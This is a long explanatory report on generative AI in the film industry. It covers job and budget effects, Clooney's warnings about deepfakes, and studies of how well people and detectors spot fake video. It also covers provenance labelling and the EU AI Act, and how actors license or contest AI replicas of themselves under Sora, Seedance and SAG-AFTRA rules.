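*Obsession* is only a partial counterexample to Gyllenhaal's warning, because horror audiences have long been willing to watch films that look cheap, while she is talking about cheap films that look expensive. If anyone can make a convincing battle scene for a few thousand dollars, a $10 million drama will lose some of its advantage over films made for much less, and it still won't have the famous characters that bring families to *Toy Story*. Her warning is most plausible for mid-budget films like this. Even a moderate fall in costs would hurt them, because a financier with $10 million could then spread the risk over several cheaper films.

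Netflix's plans fit that pattern. Sarandos said the savings would "likely be reinvested into more content", and the company could spend up to $20 billion on content in 2026, compared with $17.1 billion in 2025. So far AI hasn't led Netflix to spend less, but Sarandos didn't promise that any of the extra money would go to films made the old way.

### Jobs

Clooney is less worried about actors than about crews. At a film summit in the south of France the week after the Venice forum, he told The Ankler (*George Clooney on AI & Tech's Takeover*) that he feared most for "below-the-line jobs", meaning crew and technicians. For example, he said someone making a low-budget television show will ask a machine for an Alexandre Desplat score "that won't get me sued", and the result will be good enough. In Venice he had named visual effects supervisors among those at risk, and other speakers expected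 heavy job losses in art departments.

Entertainment jobs have fallen by 30% since their peak in 2022, according to the Miami Herald, which attributes the drop to a general contraction in Hollywood. The article doesn't specify whether the figure covers Los Angeles or the whole country. AI can't explain the early part of the fall. Sarandos said the collapsing building in *El Eternauta*, released in 2025, was the first finished footage made with generative AI in any Netflix series or film. By then the industry had already faced the 2023 strikes and a sharp rise in production costs. AI may have eliminated some jobs since, but nobody appears to have published a count, either for film as a whole or for visual effects.

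Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 and named AI as one of the reasons, according to a Reuters report quoted by Chattaway in *Newsbites*. Some of those jobs were at Prime Video, but the cuts were to office jobs across the company, so the total doesn't measure film crew jobs lost to AI. The BFI, Britain's national film body, has warned that AI could displace skilled workers, but that is a forecast rather than a count of jobs already lost.

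Erwin thinks AI will create jobs. He blames job losses on the cost and slowness of production, which make studios turn projects down, and he calls AI an "antidote". The first season of *House of David* employed 600 people. When the Miami Herald's reporter asked about the extras replaced by AI crowds on *Moses*, where the set could hold only 20, he said the series would never have existed without AI. That may well be true of *Moses*, since executives had once told him to find a smaller idea than *House of David*.

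If each production costs 30% of what it used to, however, the industry has to make more than three times as many just to spend the same amount, and less of that money may go on wages. Computing took four-fifths of *Hell Grind*'s budget, for example. Erwin also hopes to bring outsourced work back to California. Some of that work is rotoscoping, the laborious tracing of figures frame by frame, which Hollywood has mostly sent to India and other countries with lower wages, so new jobs in Los Angeles could mean job losses there. The film-maker Justine Bateman doubts that the industry needs the help. "We have more workers than we have jobs," she told Wired.

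### The replies

The most common reply to Gyllenhaal, at the forum and since, is that cheap tools let people without money make films. She acknowledged this when she made her argument. Aitore Zholdaskali, one of the directors of *Hell Grind*, said it took him ten years to get his first traditional feature made, and Bennion says he wouldn't be a film-maker without AI. In *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, Cary Woods (2026), the producer of *Kids*, argues that AI could bring stories to the screen that would otherwise never get there. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible*, went to an AI film festival expecting slop and was surprised by how human the films were.

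Gyllenhaal could still be right even if all of this is true, because newcomers can enter the industry with cheap films while the $10 million film disappears. Newcomers also have to get their films seen. The AI festival where Bennion was a finalist received more than 3,000 entries and chose ten. As the tools get cheaper, competition for an audience will get worse, and established names and advertising budgets may matter more.

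Several panellists in Venice trusted audiences to tell human films from generated ones. Darren Walker of Anonymous Content said that young people were pushing back against technology and returning to cinemas and live events. If he is right, human work could become a selling point, as it is for handmade goods. But that would probably protect only films that advertise the people in them. Hardly anyone will buy a ticket because people painted the background, and background work accounts for most of the savings and many of the crew jobs.

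According to TechRadar, Clooney replied that AI will have "the exact same problem that I have as a director", which is how to make a star. He had already described this difficulty in Ynetnews' *George Clooney on AI’s threat to Hollywood*, saying that one actor may be better and another the bigger star, and "you don't know why". He expected superhero films to suffer first and smaller stories about people to keep depending on human presence.

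That is nearly the reverse of Gyllenhaal's prediction, since her $10 million film is probably one of those smaller stories. Clooney has a point about what people go to see, but a star helps a film only if somebody pays for both. He also agreed with her about costs, predicting that people would soon make on a phone what now costs a studio a couple of hundred million dollars. A producer who can't create a star can also license an existing one, which is presumably part of the appeal of an AI Monroe or Kilmer.

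### The Kennedy group's framework

On 20 August 2026, two weeks before the forum, a group of film-makers and technologists published a proposal for telling acceptable uses of AI from worrying ones. Kathleen Kennedy, the producer of *E.T.* and *Jurassic Park*, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, had been bringing the group together privately since November 2023. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, describes the meetings, which he attended after agreeing not to name most participants. The participants included Oscar-winning film-makers, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. The group complained that "AI" had come to mean everything from an ordinary editing tool to a machine-made performance.

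The document sorts uses by how much control a person has, according to a summary by Magpie:

- Utility techniques and embedded AI do technical jobs, such as removing noise from a picture, inside software that editors already use.
- Human generative workflows use generative models under an artist's close control. The artist trains them on original work and revises the results in detail.
- Machine-generative material comes purely from prompts and substitutes for human voices, performances or stories.

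The group thinks the first two categories are eligible for copyright and the last probably isn't. It hopes studios and unions will use the categories in contracts and credits.

Its example of a human generative workflow is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short by Connie He. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* explains that the film's painted styles were too unusual for existing models, so researchers built tools that let the artists fine-tune models for those styles. Google's involvement calls for some caution, because the film used Google's own models and one of its vice-presidents took part in the meetings. The film is also a favourable example, because few commercial productions have researchers to build tools for them.

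Some cases are harder to categorize. For the parting of the Red Sea in *Moses*, Erwin's team wrote text prompts, got 18 versions in less than an hour and threw out the ones that didn't work. That seems machine-generative, but people wrote and directed the scene, and the wave was there for Kingsley to react to. The makers of *Hell Grind* replaced the actors, but they could argue that they kept close control by writing prompts of around 3,000 words and rejecting thousands of clips. The Oscars face the same difficulty. Binns and Thomas (2026) report in *Most mainstream films already use AI* that the new Oscar rules bar AI from winning acting and writing awards, but leave voters to judge how far humans directed the rest.

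The framework wouldn't stop what Gyllenhaal fears. A carefully controlled production can still employ far fewer people, and the categories don't oblige anyone to finance a $10 million drama. Magpie doubts that film-makers will get to decide the matter. Copyright is the part most likely to influence financiers. If the group is right about machine-generative work, a company that paid $4 million for a wholly generated film might be unable to stop others from copying and selling much of it. A human writer's script and anything else people had made for the film would keep their own protection, so even a financier who cares only about money has some reason to keep people involved.

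## George Clooney's warning and the AI fakes of him

Clooney said repeatedly in September 2026 that he worried more about AI's effect on news than on film. He claimed that people can't tell a fake video from a real one, and that fakes give people an excuse to dismiss real videos. The evidence for the two claims differs.

### What he said in Venice and in France

On 2 September, Clooney met reporters in Venice, where the festival was giving him a Golden Lion for lifetime achievement. "It's getting harder and harder for us to discern the truth," he said (Balmer, *Clooney tells Venice festival that AI threatens film and journalism*, Reuters, 2026). He thought the effect on real evidence was worse, because people can now dismiss something true by saying "Well, that's fake". He had recently met leading AI developers and doubted that their safeguards would keep up. "I haven't seen any great strides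 yet in success," he said (*George Clooney rings alarm bells for film and journalism*, The News International, 2026).

At the forum two days later, he was willing to treat the videos of himself and Obama as a joke. But he then asked what would happen if a video showed Vladimir Putin announcing that he had launched a first nuclear strike on the United States. "How do you discern it?" he said, in remarks published by TechRadar.

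Each time, he returned to who owns the media. At the press conference he named the Washington Post and Twitter, owned by Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, and Screen Daily reports that he added Facebook at the forum. At the Lumière summit in France on 7 September, he told The Ankler that owners were also afraid of an American administration that would "send the FCC after them", referring to the broadcasting regulator. As an example, he said Amazon had cancelled a film for fear of upsetting OpenAI's Sam Altman, though it had since been picked up elsewhere. Ownership affects fakes more directly than he described, because Musk controls both X and the company behind Grok Imagine, a video generator. His businesses can make a fake, spread it and decide whether to label it.

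Clooney doesn't want to leave the problem to government either. In Venice he joked about elderly senators asking Mark Zuckerberg how to turn a computer on, and said, "These are not the people that you want to entrust the holy grail with." The A.V. Club's *George Clooney doesn't trust the government to regulate AI* (2026) took the remark from Variety. In France he sounded more open to rules, wondering whether there were "versions where you can say, this you can't do", but he thought everybody had started too late.

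### The Obama videos and other fakes

Nobody seems to have identified the videos Clooney meant. He gave no title, platform or date, and the reports of the forum don't link to a clip. The two men are friends and have appeared together in public, including at a fundraiser for Joe Biden in June 2024, so anyone wanting to fake a conversation could start from a real photograph of them. Many video generators can use a picture as the first frame and generate the rest, but it's only a guess that these clips were made that way.

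Clooney had complained about AI fakes before. Geo News' *George Clooney reacts to his fake AI videos online* quotes an earlier Variety interview in which he described "really actually awful ones" and called them dangerous for his family. He also said Sora 2, the video generator OpenAI released in autumn 2025, "shook everybody" in Hollywood because the quality was suddenly so much better.

But fakes of him are older than that. In September 2023, a TikTok account posted a video that appeared to show Clooney giving advice in Serbian on choosing peace over needless conflict. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show George Clooney Talking About Conflict And Peace* (2023) found that somebody had made it with AI tools. The video attributed words to him that he hadn't said, though the message seems mostly harmless.

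Fakes of Obama are also common, and some need very little new video. In June 2026, after the United States refused entry to a Somali World Cup referee, a clip appeared to show Obama barring Donald Trump from his presidential centre. Only the voice was fake. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Generated Obama Voiceover Falsely Says He Barred Trump From His Presidential Center*, traced the footage to a real interview with Stephen Colbert that had aired a month before the referee was turned away.

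### The woman who thought she knew George Clooney

The best-documented harm from a fake Clooney is a fraud in Argentina, which the press reported in May 2025. According to IBTimes UK, the victim found a Facebook account that looked like Clooney's own and reportedly carried a verification badge. A message then asked whether she had a fan club card. The scammer sent videos in which Clooney seemed to thank her for her support and tell her "I love you." Posing as Clooney, the scammer said he was planning to leave his wife and needed money, and promised to help her find a job. She transferred the money to a card over about six weeks.

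IBTimes UK puts her loss at £10,000, or about $13,200. OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Impersonates George Clooney* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives more than $15,000 in an AI-generated summary. Most of the Spanish-language headlines it collects agree, but two give $300, which might be a single payment or a mistake. When she became suspicious, she reported the fraud to the FBI. None of these accounts mentions an arrest or a refund.

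The videos were only part of the deception. The badge made the account look genuine, the fan card made a first payment seem normal, and weeks of messages built up trust. She might have avoided the scam if she had been better at spotting AI video, or if she had assumed that real film stars don't ask strangers for money.

### How well people can tell

Three papers from autumn 2026 give the best current answer to Clooney's question, at least for short clips without sound. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person judged 18 everyday scenes, half real and half made with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) showed 87 people 36 clips of historical, film and nature scenes.

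*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the Putin example. Every clip shows one person speaking to a camera, in a studio or at an official podium. The researchers estimate that about 118 volunteers took part, mostly students at technical universities. In each session, a viewer judged 30 five-second clips, ten from the new collection and 20 from two older ones.

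| Study | Viewers | AI clips caught | Real clips recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | about 62% | about 64% | 62.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| Shykula and colleagues, new clips | about 118 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64% |

The split for Xue and colleagues is approximate, calculated from their two summary scores, which measure how well viewers told the clips apart and which answer they leaned towards. The 57% is the average for three ways of making AI video, and the last 64% is the average of the two columns before it.

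Random guessing would score 50%, so people still do better than chance, though not by much. The subtitle of *DF26*, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates its results. Viewers in the study called 24% of real clips fake, so they should have caught about 24% of the fakes if those had no visible flaws. On average, they caught more than twice that share.

One generator, an open model called LTX 2.3 released in March 2026, did reach that level. When the researchers gave it the first frame of a real video and let it continue, viewers caught 25.2% of the resulting fakes. They caught 47.5% of clips from Google's Veo 3.1 and 76.5% from Grok Imagine.

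Detection rates are changing quickly. In an older study, Sarfraz and colleagues found that clips animated from a still picture were the easiest fakes to spot, at 79%. Shykula and colleagues tested newer models, and viewers caught between 25% and 46% of such clips. The subjects and viewers also differed, so the newer models may not account for the whole gap, but the 79% figure is no longer reliable. The same method would suit a fake conversation between two men who have often been photographed together.

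A cleaner comparison uses the same viewers, who caught 74.5% of the fakes in one older collection and 69.8% in the other, but 52.6% of the new ones. Their accuracy on real clips hardly changed. Most of the older fakes are replaced or animated faces, and even among those, a few tools fooled viewers well. Viewers caught fakes made with InSwapper, the face-replacement method with the suspiciously high likeness score, in only 20 of 46 attempts. Face replacement can therefore fool people in a silent five-second clip, though that is a much easier test than Gyllenhaal's.

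IBTimes UK advises readers to look for unnatural blinking, mismatched shadows and extra fingers. These flaws still reveal some fakes, but their absence is no longer strong evidence that an image or video is real.

Xue and colleagues also asked people to predict how well they would do. Their average guess, 62%, was almost exactly right. But people placed themselves about 13 percentile points too high when they compared themselves with other Americans, and those who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be more overconfident. Viewers who were surer of their judgements than their results justified were also more willing to share the clips and more likely to call them human-made. This correlation doesn't prove that confidence causes sharing.

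Viewers in all three tests were told to look for fakes, unlike people scrolling through their phones. But the videos in the two larger tests had no sound, and a real viewer may know enough about Clooney to doubt that he would say a particular thing.

### What software can add

Detection software's performance has dropped more than people's. Researchers usually score it by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scores 50. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors on an older collection of face fakes and on their own clips. The detector that did best on the older fakes dropped from 94.3 to 49.8 on the new clips, where the highest score from any detector was 69.7.

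All nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of altered faces published in 2019. When the researchers retrained the strongest detector on clips from one recent open model, it scored at least 93 on three commercial generators absent from its training data, but 69.9 on a fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining it on clips from a different open model lowered its average score. Much of the failure therefore comes from old training data. Developers can replace that data, but they have to keep doing so and can't be sure which new material will help.

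Software and people also miss different fakes. The LTX clips that viewers could hardly distinguish from real ones were among the easier fakes for three of the detectors, which scored between 79.5 and 83.8. A newsroom could sensibly use both software and human reviewers.

However, laboratory clips are cleaner than the videos people see on their phones. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tested detectors on 10,000 videos compressed to imitate social media sites. Compression removes faint traces that detectors depend on, while the flaws of ordinary camera lenses can look like traces of AI and trigger false alarms. None of the detectors handled both problems.

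*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) is closer still to what Clooney had in mind, because its fakes show emergencies. Seven detectors, set to flag no more than 5% of real videos, caught an average of 5.7% of the original fakes and 2.8% of the fakes after the kinds of changes that online sharing makes. Skyra, a newer type of detector built on a language model that takes visual input, recognised about half of the original fakes and 1.2% of the altered ones.

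Paid services may do better, but the evidence on them is older. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024, in which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. Those fakes came from tools now two years out of date, so the result doesn't show how well any service works today.

### Looking for the source instead

Fact-checkers can often identify a fake by finding the original footage instead of analyzing the image. Thompson found the interview that the Obama clip came from, and it contained no such remarks. This method produces evidence that anyone can check, but it only works when a fake reuses real footage, because a video made entirely by a generator has no original.

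The useful evidence about Putin's nuclear strike would also come from outside the video. Early-warning satellites would detect a launch, other governments would react, and reporters in several countries would try to confirm it. If the only sign of a nuclear war were a clip on one account, there would be strong reason to disbelieve it. A familiar channel isn't enough to prove that a broadcast is real. In June 2023 hackers used radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine to broadcast a fake Putin address announcing martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin denied it the same day, but some listeners would have been frightened before then.

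Clooney's example is therefore one of the easier fakes to disprove, though it could do great damage before anyone did. The clips he called a joke are harder to disprove because a private conversation between two people leaves no satellite data. The best evidence that it never happened may be that both of them deny it, which they might also do if they were guilty.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this problem the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). It is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a real recording as an AI fake, and it grows as the public learns how good fakes have become.

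Donald Trump, for example, has twice attributed real images to AI. In August 2024 he claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport, though thousands of people were there and several news organisations had filmed them. In September 2025 he said that a video of someone throwing objects from a White House window was probably AI, after his staff had told reporters that it showed maintenance work. He then joked that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

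Sometimes the doubt starts with the audience. In July 2024 Biden, who was ill with Covid and had just left the presidential race, phoned a Harris campaign event. The call was real, but DW's *Viral video claims Biden-Harris call made by AI* (2024) discusses a video claiming that his voice was artificial. At the time, conspiracy theorists were asking whether he was alive.

*The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether such claims persuade people, using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read an invented response in which the politician either said that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around, or blamed opponents for spreading lies and appealed to supporters. Others read an apology or were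 given no response. The researchers then compared how much each group still supported the politician.

Both kinds of false claim worked against written reports, raising support for the politician within their own party and among others by more than apologising or staying silent did. The claims mostly failed against video, because people had watched the politician say the words. They didn't reduce general trust in the media, which counts against the broadest version of Clooney's fear.

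The finding about video is the most likely to be out of date. The team ran its experiments between 2020 and 2022, before the public had tools that could make a convincing video from a sentence, so participants had good reason to think a video of a politician was real. The 2026 viewers described above called between 24% and 36% of real clips fake, even without a politician claiming they were. Video still deserves more trust than an unsupported written claim, but it probably gives less protection than it did in 2022.

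Those error rates also imply that casual accusations of AI will usually be wrong. If one video in 20 were fake and viewers judged as they did for Shykula and colleagues, then out of 1,000 videos they would correctly flag 26 fakes and wrongly flag 228 real ones. About nine accusations in ten would be wrong. People who haven't been asked to look for fakes would surely accuse less often, and the share of fakes varies from place to place. But when fakes are a small minority, even modestly suspicious viewers will accuse more real videos than fake ones.

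Experiments on warnings support Clooney here. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), found that general warnings didn't help people identify altered political videos and made them more inclined to disbelieve real ones. Clooney's claim that nobody can discern the truth is a warning of this kind, so it may have the same effect.

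Deepfakes seem to leave more people unsure than deceived. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a well-known fake in which Obama insults Trump. About one in six of those who saw a deceptive version believed it, and roughly a third weren't sure. Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

### Does a warning label undo the damage?

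A label on a specific fake is more precise than a general warning because it doesn't tell people to distrust everything else, but it may not undo the fake's influence on them. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), with three experiments on fewer than 700 people in total. Participants watched a fake video in which someone seemed to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing, some after reading a warning that it was fake. They all then answered questions about whether the person was guilty.

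Most participants still relied on the confession, including many who said they believed the warning. The researchers can't rule out that the task encouraged this, since people who are shown a video and questioned about it may assume its content is supposed to matter. Even so, the result is a bad sign for Clooney, because a viewer may know he never said those things to Obama and still think slightly worse of him.

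The label also has to appear early enough for viewers to see it. In October 2025 social media users shared an AI video, made by the Russian state broadcaster RT, in which Obama, Ursula von der Leyen and other leaders seemed to admit to damaging allegations. Euronews' *AI video circulates showing Western leaders making shock revelations* (2025) notes that the video's disclaimer came towards the end, so anyone who stopped watching early would miss it and anyone reposting an extract could cut it off.

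### Signed records of origin

Another approach is to attach proof to a file when it is made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or program that follows the standard records what made the file, when, and how it was later edited. It computes a short fingerprint of the picture data and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture without adding a new signed entry, the fingerprint no longer matches the picture.

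This helps most against the liar's dividend. A news agency whose camera signed a recording can answer "that's AI" with evidence, not just its reputation. The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a signing camera will also sign a picture of a screen playing a fake. The record's reliability also depends on the equipment. In September 2025 Nikon cancelled the certificates behind its signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could be made to sign an image that lacked a genuine record.

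A missing record means almost nothing, because most cameras still don't sign their files and many websites strip the information from uploaded files. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with a signed record to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to see it.

Invisible watermarks survive some of this handling because they are part of the picture. Google puts one called SynthID into its generators' output. But a watermark identifies only the tools that add it, and someone running an open model on their own computer can often leave it out. Visible marks are even easier to avoid. Shykula and colleagues bought clips from four commercial generators through Higgsfield, the platform behind *Hell Grind*, and made sure that none carried a visible watermark or logo. They left out official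 statements because the platform's rules restricted them, but someone planning to fake Putin might ignore those rules.

### The EU's labelling duty

The European Union has already attempted the kind of regulation Clooney distrusts. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that make AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can read. It also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to tell the audience that it is artificial. For an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, a notice that doesn't spoil the viewing is enough, so an AI Monroe in *Flesh Impact* would probably have needed no more than a line in the credits.

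The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. EU negotiators had agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. As of 5 December, it was too soon to know how well companies were complying. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The law works better against companies than against the people who faked Clooney. The duty to tell the audience doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, such as making a joke video at home, and the Argentine scammer would have ignored that duty. The duty on toolmakers could still help in both cases if the toolmaker complies, the mark survives reposting, and the platform shows it to viewers.

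## How living actors license or block AI copies of themselves

Gyllenhaal also said in Venice that someone she respects had suggested she ask living actors who trust her for their likenesses and use these to make a film. She described the request as theoretical and didn't say that the person worked for an AI company, though CP24 presents her account as a revelation that AI companies want to license actors' images. No film or contract is known to have come of it.

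### What the actors would have signed

A likeness deal usually starts with a scan. The actor sits inside a ring of cameras and runs through a series of expressions while the cameras photograph the head from every side, then reads aloud so that a model can learn the voice. The scan is becoming optional because models such as MYSTIQUE need only a few photos. A director could build a usable face from an actor's old films, which makes the contract more important than the equipment.

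The hardest term to write is probably scope. An actor might allow a replica in one named film but not in its sequel or advertising, or might let software change a performance but not invent one. The contract also has to say how long the permission lasts and who keeps the trained model afterwards. Metaphysic said the models used on *Here* stayed within the project. Approving a script doesn't cover how a replica delivers each line, so the actor would also need to see finished scenes. A flat fee becomes a worse deal for the actor the more the film uses the replica.

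California's AB 2602 restricts the vaguest of these deals. The governor signed it in September 2024, along with the law on dead performers, according to a SAG-AFTRA timeline. The law makes a replica clause unenforceable if it lets the replica replace work the actor would have done in person and lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and if the actor had neither a lawyer nor a union contract covering the matter. All three conditions must apply, so a star with a good lawyer can still sign away broad rights to a replica.

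Gyllenhaal called the idea a "completely and absolutely different paradigm" from how she works, rather than objecting to any particular term. The collaboration she described to the forum, as Screen Daily reported it, needs actors to be present, not just to supply a likeness.

Her wording suggests a second objection, though she didn't spell it out. She said that her actors trust her and that "they should trust me". Her concern may have been that the proposal would use that trust to get consent the actors might refuse a company, and that she would then be answerable for whatever happened to their faces. This objection doesn't apply to every replica. Hanks and Wright agreed to younger versions of themselves in *Here*, but they were on set every day and could see the result.

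### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, never got an offer. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing ten-second clips. To prevent impersonation, users who wanted to appear in videos had to follow a series of instructions to prove who they were, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). They could then let friends use their likeness. OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that they could withdraw permission at any time, and see and delete any video that included them, even other people's drafts. They could also control how their copy looked, for example by requiring it to wear a fedora. OpenAI said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who hadn't signed up.

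The block failed during the invitation-only launch, when users made clips with Cranston's face and voice, and he complained to the union. On 20 October, SAG-AFTRA (2025) published a joint statement with Cranston, OpenAI, the talent agencies CAA and United Talent Agency (UTA), and the agents' trade association. OpenAI "expressed regret" for what it called unintentional generations. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* describes this expression of regret as an apology.

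Accounts also differ on how much OpenAI changed. NPR (2025) reported that the company had announced an "opt-in" policy, which suggests a new rule. But the joint statement says opt-in had been the policy for voices and likenesses from the start, and OpenAI's launch page supports this. OpenAI therefore kept its rule but changed how it enforced it, by strengthening the filters and promising to answer complaints quickly. The statement doesn't describe the new filters, set a deadline for answering complaints, mention any payment to Cranston or set a penalty if the filters fail again.

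CAA and UTA had been much angrier earlier in the month. Fortune (2025) reported that both opted their clients out of Sora 2, and that UTA called the app "exploitation, not innovation". An opt-in rule should have made opting out unnecessary, which suggests that the agencies didn't believe the rule was working. CAA said the app exposed its clients to "significant risk", a statement also quoted in TheWrap's *CAA Takes Hard Line Against OpenAI’s Sora*. Meanwhile, some celebrities had agreed to let users generate their likenesses.

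When Sora launched, users couldn't make a video from a photo with people in it. By 23 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), they could upload such photos after attesting that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI relied on the uploader's word as evidence of consent, but applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made with verified likenesses.

The next day, OpenAI announced that it was closing the app, AP (2026) reported. The website and app shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the version for outside developers. The actors' objections don't seem to have been the reason. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes OpenAI as simplifying its product range, and The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* refers to cuts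 to "server-intensive" side projects. The closure also ended Disney's deal to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora. The deal excluded actors' faces and voices, which a studio can't license merely because it owns the film.

After OpenAI shut down Sora, a human rights group reposted The Verge's article *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) and drew attention to complaints that people harmed by Sora videos still had no redress. Closing a generator doesn't remove clips people have already copied elsewhere.

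Sora may also come back. In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers. Its founders are Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, Bill Peebles, who used to lead the Sora team, and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The start-up would adapt and sell Sora, and OpenAI would receive shares. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) adds that the two sides hadn't decided whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. With the weights, it could retrain the model and write its own rules on likeness. It hasn't been reported whether OpenAI's promises to Cranston and the union would bind the start-up.

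### Seedance 2.0 and the fake stars

In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released the video generator Seedance 2.0. The best-known clip showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. The Irish film-maker Ruairi Robinson, who posted it, said the prompt was two lines long. Other clips mixed film stars with superheroes and game characters, and some drew millions of views, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis.

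This time the studios led the response. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of a "virtual smash-and-grab of Disney's IP", according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*. Paramount sent one too, and Netflix called Seedance a "high-speed piracy engine" in its own legal notice, according to Convergence Now's *Hollywood, Unions Move Against ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0*. SAG-AFTRA also condemned the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses, saying it hurt their ability to earn a living, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*.

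The studios' legal claims don't protect the actors much. An expert quoted by Information Age (2026) distinguished copying a character from copying an actor's face. Spider-Man comes from artwork that somebody owns, so a recognisable copy may infringe copyright even in a short clip, but nobody holds copyright in Cruise's or Pitt's face. If the fight uses no character, set or footage from a film, a studio may have nothing to sue over, and the actors would have to rely on their own publicity rights. Neither actor appears to have sued. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) asks what data ByteDance used to train the model. The answer could matter to both studios and actors, because training a model on Cruise's films to reproduce his face probably involved copying a studio's property.

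ByteDance acknowledged the concerns within days and promised stronger safeguards. When it added the model to its editing app CapCut the following month, it reportedly blocked videos made from pictures of real faces. This stops users from animating a photo of an actor but wouldn't necessarily stop them from requesting the actor's likeness in a written prompt. By autumn, Korean directors were using version 2.5 of the model in their films.

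Cranston got an admission, stronger filters and a public promise from OpenAI in about three weeks, without suing. His side had some leverage because OpenAI wanted Hollywood's business and already supported a federal law on replicas. ByteDance received legal threats, which are easier to enforce in principle, but these mostly concerned the studios' property. No actor in either dispute won a ruling that others could use against the next AI generator.

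### The union's rules

SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 performers and media professionals, has more power over film and television producers because they have signed a contract with it. The detailed replica rules date from the 2023 contract, which ended a four-month strike and expired on 30 June 2026. The terms given here are from that contract, and the negotiations to replace it may have changed them, particularly on synthetic performers.

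The rules depend on how the producer made the replica. If an actor helps make it while working on a film, for example by being scanned, the producer needs the actor's consent to a reasonably specific description of how the film will use it. Time spent being scanned counts as work. If the replica performs scenes the actor didn't, the producer pays the actor for the days it estimates they would have taken the actor in person. At the minimum rate of $1,246 a day in the contract's final year, a supporting actor whose replica replaced ten days' work would have earned $12,460, plus later payments when the film was shown again. Using the replica in another film requires new consent and a new payment.

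A producer who builds a replica from existing material, without hiring the actor for the purpose, still needs the actor's consent. But the contract sets no minimum fee, so the actor has to bargain for one. That would suit a star, but an unknown actor has little to bargain with. Gyllenhaal's hypothetical film could have fallen under either set of rules, depending on whether her actors came in for a scan or just gave permission to use their old films.

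A producer doesn't need consent to alter a performance that remains substantially as scripted, performed or recorded, though people can still argue about how much of an expression software may change. Producers also don't need consent to make replicas from existing material for uses protected by the free-speech clause of the US constitution's First Amendment, such as satire, criticism and biographical drama.

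A synthetic performer is a computer-made character that looks like a real actor but isn't recognisable as any particular one. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, whose creator, Eline Van der Velden, caused an outcry in September 2025 by presenting her as an actress that talent agents might sign. In Fortune (2025), the former child actor Mara Wilson asked why nobody could have hired one of the "hundreds of living young women" whose faces, she said, were used to make the character. The 2023 contract doesn't ban such characters, but a producer who wants to use one in place of a human must notify the union and offer to bargain over it. The producer needs an individual actor's consent only if the software is prompted with that actor's name and a main facial feature, such as the eyes, and the result clearly resembles the actor.

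Most of the women Wilson had in mind would get nothing, because a face blended from hundreds of people resembles none of them closely enough. *Support Artists Not Algorithms*, a law review article, quotes the union's statement that creativity "is, and should remain, human-centered". Before the 2026 talks, the union's negotiators suggested a fee on synthetic performers, nicknamed the "Tilly tax", which would make software less attractive as a cheap substitute for actors.

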